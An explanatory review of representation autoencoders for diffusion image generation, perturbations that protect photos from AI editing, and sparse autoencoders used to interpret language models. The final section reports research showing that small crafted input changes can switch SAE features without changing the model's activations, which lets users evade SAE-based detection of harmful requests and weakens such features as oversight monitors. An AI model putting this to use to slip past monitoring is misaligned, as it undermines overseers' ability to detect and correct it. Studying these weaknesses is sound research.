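Zheng and colleagues replace the VAE's encoder with a frozen pretrained network, usually DINOv2, and train only a decoder. The code in their representation autoencoder (RAE) has 256 positions with 768 numbers each, or 196,608 in total, as many as there are pixel values in the image. The code therefore doesn't compress the image, but a linear probe can extract the image's content from it.

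At first, a standard generator did much worse with this code than with SD-VAE's (an FID of 23.08 against 7.13). Zheng and colleagues found that the generator's internal layers had to be at least as wide as the code, which has 768 numbers at each position, and that a code this large needed more noise during training. They also trained the decoder on slightly noisy codes, as a VAE does, because a generator's codes are never perfect. This worsened the reconstruction FID from 0.49 to 0.57 but improved the generation FID from 4.81 to 4.28.

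With these changes, the generator trained 47 times faster than SiT-XL, a comparable model that uses SD-VAE codes. This comparison excludes the pretraining of DINOv2. A further change to the generator lowered the FID to 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. Guidance steers generation using a second, weaker prediction.

The size of the code does not explain the improvement. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same generator on raw pixels in patches of 768 numbers, it reached an FID of 30.56, far worse than the 2.16 it reached with DINOv2 features after equally long training. The way the features are organised makes them easier to generate, but this comparison doesn't show whether the cause is their semantic content or another property.

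*Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to generating images from text. On two benchmarks, its model trained 4.0 and 4.6 times faster than one using the autoencoder from FLUX, a leading image generator. In later training on a small set of high-quality images, the models using FLUX's autoencoder overfitted badly after 64 passes through the data, while the RAE models remained stable through 256.

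The RAE was still worse at reconstruction than the FLUX autoencoder, with an FID of 0.44 against 0.29 on ImageNet and 1.62 against 0.64 on images of text. Semantic features seem to lose the most in fine details such as lettering. As *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains, a successor, RAEv2, averages features from several layers of the pretrained network to try to recover detail. The earlier layers retain more of the fine spatial structure.

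The VAE can also be trained further, together with the generator. *REPA-E* (Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made training 45 times faster than the usual method and improved the VAE's code. With a similar approach, *SpeeDiff* (2026) reports a 9.45 per cent improvement in the code's probe accuracy. The low scores of earlier autoencoders therefore seem to come largely from training them on reconstruction alone.

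### Whether a generator needs a semantic code

A generator can learn the content of images by itself, as Rombach and colleagues intended. In Zheng and colleagues' own comparison, REPA, which uses ordinary SD-VAE codes, reached an FID of 1.29 with guidance, and SiD2, which works directly on pixels, reached 1.38. The RAE's 1.13 is only slightly better. These systems differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a semantic code mainly saves training time. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) also cites strong pixel-based generators as evidence that compressed codes are not strictly necessary.

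REPA aligns the generator's internal features with pretrained features and leaves the autoencoder unchanged. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, used REPA to find out which property of the pretrained features helps. Across 27 pretrained encoders, probe accuracy was only weakly correlated with image quality (0.26). Measures of spatial structure, which is high when nearby patches have more similar features than distant ones, had correlations with image quality of about 0.85 or more.

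SAM2-S had a probe accuracy of only 24.1 per cent, yet it helped the generator more than PE-Core-G, which scored 82.8 per cent. In a more controlled test, Singh and colleagues mixed a summary of the whole image into every patch of the DINOv2 features. As they mixed in more of the summary, probe accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.5 per cent, but the generator's FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. The summary made the patches more alike, which weakened the spatial structure.

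These experiments changed the features that guide the generator, not the code it generates. *Diffusing in the Right Space* (2026) studied the codes and found that semantic separability and spatial structure both predicted image quality, and that the two together predicted it better than either alone.

The linear probe may also be the wrong test. Suppose the class of an image depends on a direction in the code with a variance of 0.01, while texture varies along another direction with a variance of 1. A linear probe can still detect the class by giving the first direction a larger weight. But a diffusion model adds equal noise in both directions, which hides the class long before it hides the texture. *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore runs the probe on only the directions in which the code varies most, and finds that this score correlates strongly with image quality while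 ordinary probe accuracy does not.

*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) compares 13 publicly available VAEs and offers another explanation, which does not involve semantics. It argues that reconstruction is easiest when the codes of different images are far apart, whereas generation works better when they overlap. A diffusion model often produces codes between those of real images, and the decoder may turn these into unrealistic images if the real images' codes are far apart. Mathieu and colleagues thought β controlled this same overlap between codes.

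### Small changes to the image

Codes with more semantic content are not necessarily more stable. *SVG-T2I* (2025) compared features of the same image at different resolutions and found that a VAE's features changed less than DINO's, even though they had less semantic structure. *VFM-VAE* (2025) reports that a VA-VAE's code agrees notably less with the pretrained features when the input is slightly perturbed. As with over-sensitive ordinary VAEs, training on unaltered images did not ensure stability on altered ones.

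Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed using this sensitivity to help protect photographs published online from being altered with image generators. Owners would add an imperceptible perturbation to their photographs before publishing them. The perturbation disrupts the generator, for instance by causing its encoder to produce a misleading code, so that edits to the photograph look unrealistic.

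Such protection may not last, because the owner has to choose the perturbation before publishing the photograph, while an editor can later resize or clean the image, or use a generator with a different encoder. A perturbation designed for SD-VAE may have no effect on a system that encodes images with SigLIP-2. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs policy support to be fully effective, and propose that the companies developing the generators, rather than individual users, implement and maintain the protection.

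### How sparse autoencoders differ from VAEs

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Individual numbers in these lists are often hard to interpret, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to describe each list as a combination of a few features. They hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as a mention of a city or a line of code.

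In a basic SAE, the strength fᵢ of each feature and the reconstruction x̂ of the activations x are

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The encoder learns the weights wᵢ and bᵢ, and the decoder learns a direction dᵢ of fixed length for each feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term, the L1 penalty, raises the loss when many features are active at once. Another design, TopK, keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, without an L1 penalty.

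A VAE's code is normally much smaller than its input, whereas an SAE usually has many more features than there are activations, and nearly all of those features are zero for any given input. Unlike a VAE, an SAE adds no noise and has no prior.

The L1 penalty can favour one orientation of the code over another, which a standard normal prior cannot do. A single feature with a strength of 1 has a penalty of λ. Rotating the code by 45 degrees replaces it with two features, each with a strength of 0.71, and raises the penalty to 1.41λ. Sparsity is therefore the kind of inductive bias that the impossibility theorem requires. But it may not suit the model's activations, and several sets of features could be about equally sparse.

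### Features that change with the random seed

The features an SAE learns depend on its random seed as well as on the data and the sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on activations from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds.

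Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. SAEs with the L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the language model uses. A model may also have a concept even if one SAE has no feature for it.

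A feature that does not recur across SAEs may still reflect something real. Suppose a language model stores the month of the year as an angle in a two-dimensional plane. One SAE could cover the plane with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another could use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature in one SAE is at least 60 degrees from every feature in the other, so comparing them would probably yield no matches, even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

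Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues reported evidence of this effect in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. In an artificial model with known features, SAEs recovered the right subspaces, such as the plane in the example, but divided them differently from seed to seed.

They also found that the stable features contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the language model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. This makes the 30 per cent figure less worrying for someone who wants to know roughly what a model represents, but it remains a problem for anyone who interprets a particular feature without checking that it recurs.

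### Features that change with the input

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a language model's input could alter the features that an SAE detects. In most of the scenarios tested, they could, without notably affecting the language model's own activations. The SAE was therefore reacting strongly to small differences in those activations.

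TopK shows how this could happen. Suppose an SAE keeps only the strongest feature, and the top two have strengths of 0.51 and 0.50. Raising the second by 0.02 makes the SAE keep it instead of the first. If the two features have similar directions, the reconstructed activations barely change, but a person reading the labels sees a different explanation.

How much this matters depends on how people use the SAE. A researcher studying ordinary text may never encounter such inputs, but a company that uses SAE features to detect harmful requests has to expect that some users will try to avoid detection. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring and oversight unless further processing makes them more robust.

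Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest trying to keep only the features that recur across seeds. This would help if those features also resist small changes to the input, but a feature can recur in every training run and still be easy to switch on or off. The two teams studied these forms of stability separately.
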